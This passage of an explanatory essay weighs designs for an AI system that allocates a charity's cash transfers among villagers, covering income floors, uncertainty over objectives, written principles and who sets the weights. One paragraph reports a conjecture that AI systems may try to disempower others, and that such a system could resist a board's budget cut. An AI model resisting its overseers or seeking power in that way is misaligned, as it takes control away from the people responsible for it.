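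A floor can also be too demanding. If one villager needed constant medical care to reach a health threshold, the system might spend the whole budget on her and still not get her there. An income floor of 60 may also be too low for a villager who can't walk and has to pay for transport. Separate floors for each capability would handle her case better, but the system would need to know far more about each person, and the designer would have to decide which floor came first if there wasn't enough money for all of them.

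This is the easiest of the five designs for a villager to contest. If her income is 55, she can ask why she was left below the floor. She can make that complaint without a theory of welfare, and an auditor can check it.

### Several objectives at once

The designer may not know which objective is right. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should be uncertain about their objectives, and that they should not have utility functions in the strict sense. His argument comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that some plausible principles about such outcomes can't all be true. One of his results involves a circle of four comparisons:

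1. Ten people each have a welfare of 100.
2. The same ten have 101, and a huge crowd of extra people have 1. This should be no worse, since the ten have gained and the others have lives worth living.
3. Everyone, including the crowd, has 2. This should be at least as good if the crowd is large enough, since nearly everybody has gained and the inequality has gone.
4. Everyone has 3. This is better, since everyone is better off.

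The fourth outcome should therefore be better than the first. But many people also think that some small population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the ten people are such a population, the first outcome is at least as good as the fourth. No utility function can satisfy all four comparisons, because it would have to give the fourth outcome a higher number than the first and also a number that is no higher.

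Eckersley points out that learning the objective from people would not avoid this problem, because their answers contain the same conflicts and the result would still be a single ranking. The designer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

He suggests two ways to include uncertainty. In the first, a system may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that it must leave at least two of the four comparisons in the circle open, because settling any three would settle the fourth as well. In the second, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. Since at least one of the four must be false, their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, so at least one comparison has a probability of 1/4 or more of being false. With a circle of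 n comparisons, this lower bound is 1/n.

Cash transfers can affect who exists, for example by preventing infant deaths, so the theorem is somewhat relevant to the charity's system. But two of the theorem's four comparisons involve populations of different sizes. If the same five villagers exist whatever the system does, only the other two apply, and ranking outcomes by total welfare satisfies both without creating a circle. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as freedom and fairness, but he doesn't prove this for a case like the village. The charity has a simpler reason to be uncertain, since it doesn't know how much reducing poverty is worth compared with increasing welfare.

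Suppose the designer has 60% confidence in total welfare and 40% in the squared-gap index. The two objectives rank the three plans differently, but both rank all three above giving the money to the richest villager. If the system acts only on rankings that both objectives share, it can rule out that gift and many others, but must then ask a person to choose. Doing nothing while it waits would be a poor policy, since both objectives rank doing nothing below all three plans.

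With probabilities, the system can decide more by itself. One of Eckersley's rules is to choose the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. The shop plan has a 60% chance of being best and the need plan 40%, so if the required margin were 30 percentage points, the system would ask. This rule would never choose the middle plan, which isn't best under either objective, though many people would regard it as the obvious compromise. If we score each objective from 0 for the worst of the three plans to 1 for the best, the middle plan has the highest expected score, 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the shop plan and 0.40 for the need plan. But this puts the two objectives on a common scale, and so sets the kind of exchange rate between them that Eckersley distrusts.

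He also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that systems uncertain of their objectives will not try to unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. That exception could cover many cases. For example, a charity board that planned to cut the budget would threaten both welfare and the reduction of poverty, so a system unsure which of the two was its objective would have a reason to resist the cut.

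For a small charity, the main benefit of this design is that it brings disagreements to a person's attention. Villagers can inspect the list of candidate objectives and point out that theirs is missing. The confidence levels are harder to defend, because a figure like 60% can be a value judgement that looks like an estimate.

### A principle in words

The designer could instead write a principle and let a language model interpret it, as developers do with their models' constitutions. "Do the most good you can, looking first to those in greatest need" might lead the model to any of the three plans, because "looking first" could mean giving the poorest villager all she needs before considering anyone else, or only giving her gains more weight.

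This design assumes that the model understands hardship well enough to fill such gaps, and that it fills them consistently. It could take into account that a villager buys water or can't walk, even if no formula included either fact. But it might also give different answers about two villages that differ only in their names. Ajayi and colleagues found inconsistencies in models' choices, which is a reason to expect some trouble of this kind.

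Anyone can read a written principle, and a villager can use it to object to a decision. It is much harder to know how the model applied the principle, since its stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice. The charity could test the model on hundreds of invented villages and work out what weights its choices imply, as Björkegren and colleagues did for PROGRESA. If it kept choosing divisions like the middle plan, it would behave much like a system with the weight of 1/120, and people could discuss whether they wanted that.

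A formal theory can help with this checking even if it doesn't control the system. London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for experts in ethics and AI, and say they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with it. The charity's staff could use a list of basic capabilities to review the system's decisions while the system worked from the written principle.

### Who chooses the weights?

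All five designs include a judgement about whose gains should count for more. Even the design that uses welfare alone gives every villager's welfare a weight of one. Rosenfeld and Xu leave such choices to a real or fictitious social planner who represents society's preferences, so the designer still needs to know who that planner is. They acknowledge that critics object to relying on a central planner.

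*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone affected. In one example, a man builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network and keeps running it after learning that it increases political polarisation. The system does what he wants but harms other people. Similarly, the charity's director might want a low headcount ratio to show to donors. A system that achieved this by neglecting the poorest villager would be directly aligned with the director.

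Korinek and Balwit think that perfect social alignment is unattainable, and that in practice society can supply only a partial ordering of outcomes. Such an ordering would probably rule out giving the money to the richest villager, but not decide between the three plans.

The villagers could vote on the plans. The two poorest would choose the need plan, which gives each of them the highest income, and the shopkeeper would choose the shop plan. If the other two villagers, who receive nothing under any plan, abstained, the need plan would win two votes to one, although it adds least to total welfare. Voting would be a fair way to settle some disputes, but the result would mostly reflect who stood to gain. It would be better for people to discuss the weights before they know which villages will receive money or what the system would give them.

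The people consulted would need time to work out what they care about. Keeney reports that people typically list only about half of the values that matter to them in an important decision, and that the ones they miss matter just as much. He recommends asking each person separately, because members of a group tend to anchor on what others say. *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, a study of Swiss maternity care, collected goals from several groups, asked why each goal was important, and then removed overlaps to avoid double counting. A charity could do the same with recipients, neighbours and donors.

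Collecting people's values does not determine how to trade them off, so somebody has to choose. For a government programme, the legislature has the best claim, since it answers to both taxpayers and recipients. A charity has a weaker mandate. Its donors may decide what to fund, but they don't live with the results, so recipients should have a real share in setting the weights and a way to appeal decisions. The designer has less standing than any of them. She may be right that poverty is bad in itself, or that only welfare counts, but being right would not entitle her to settle the matter for recipients by writing her view into the objective.
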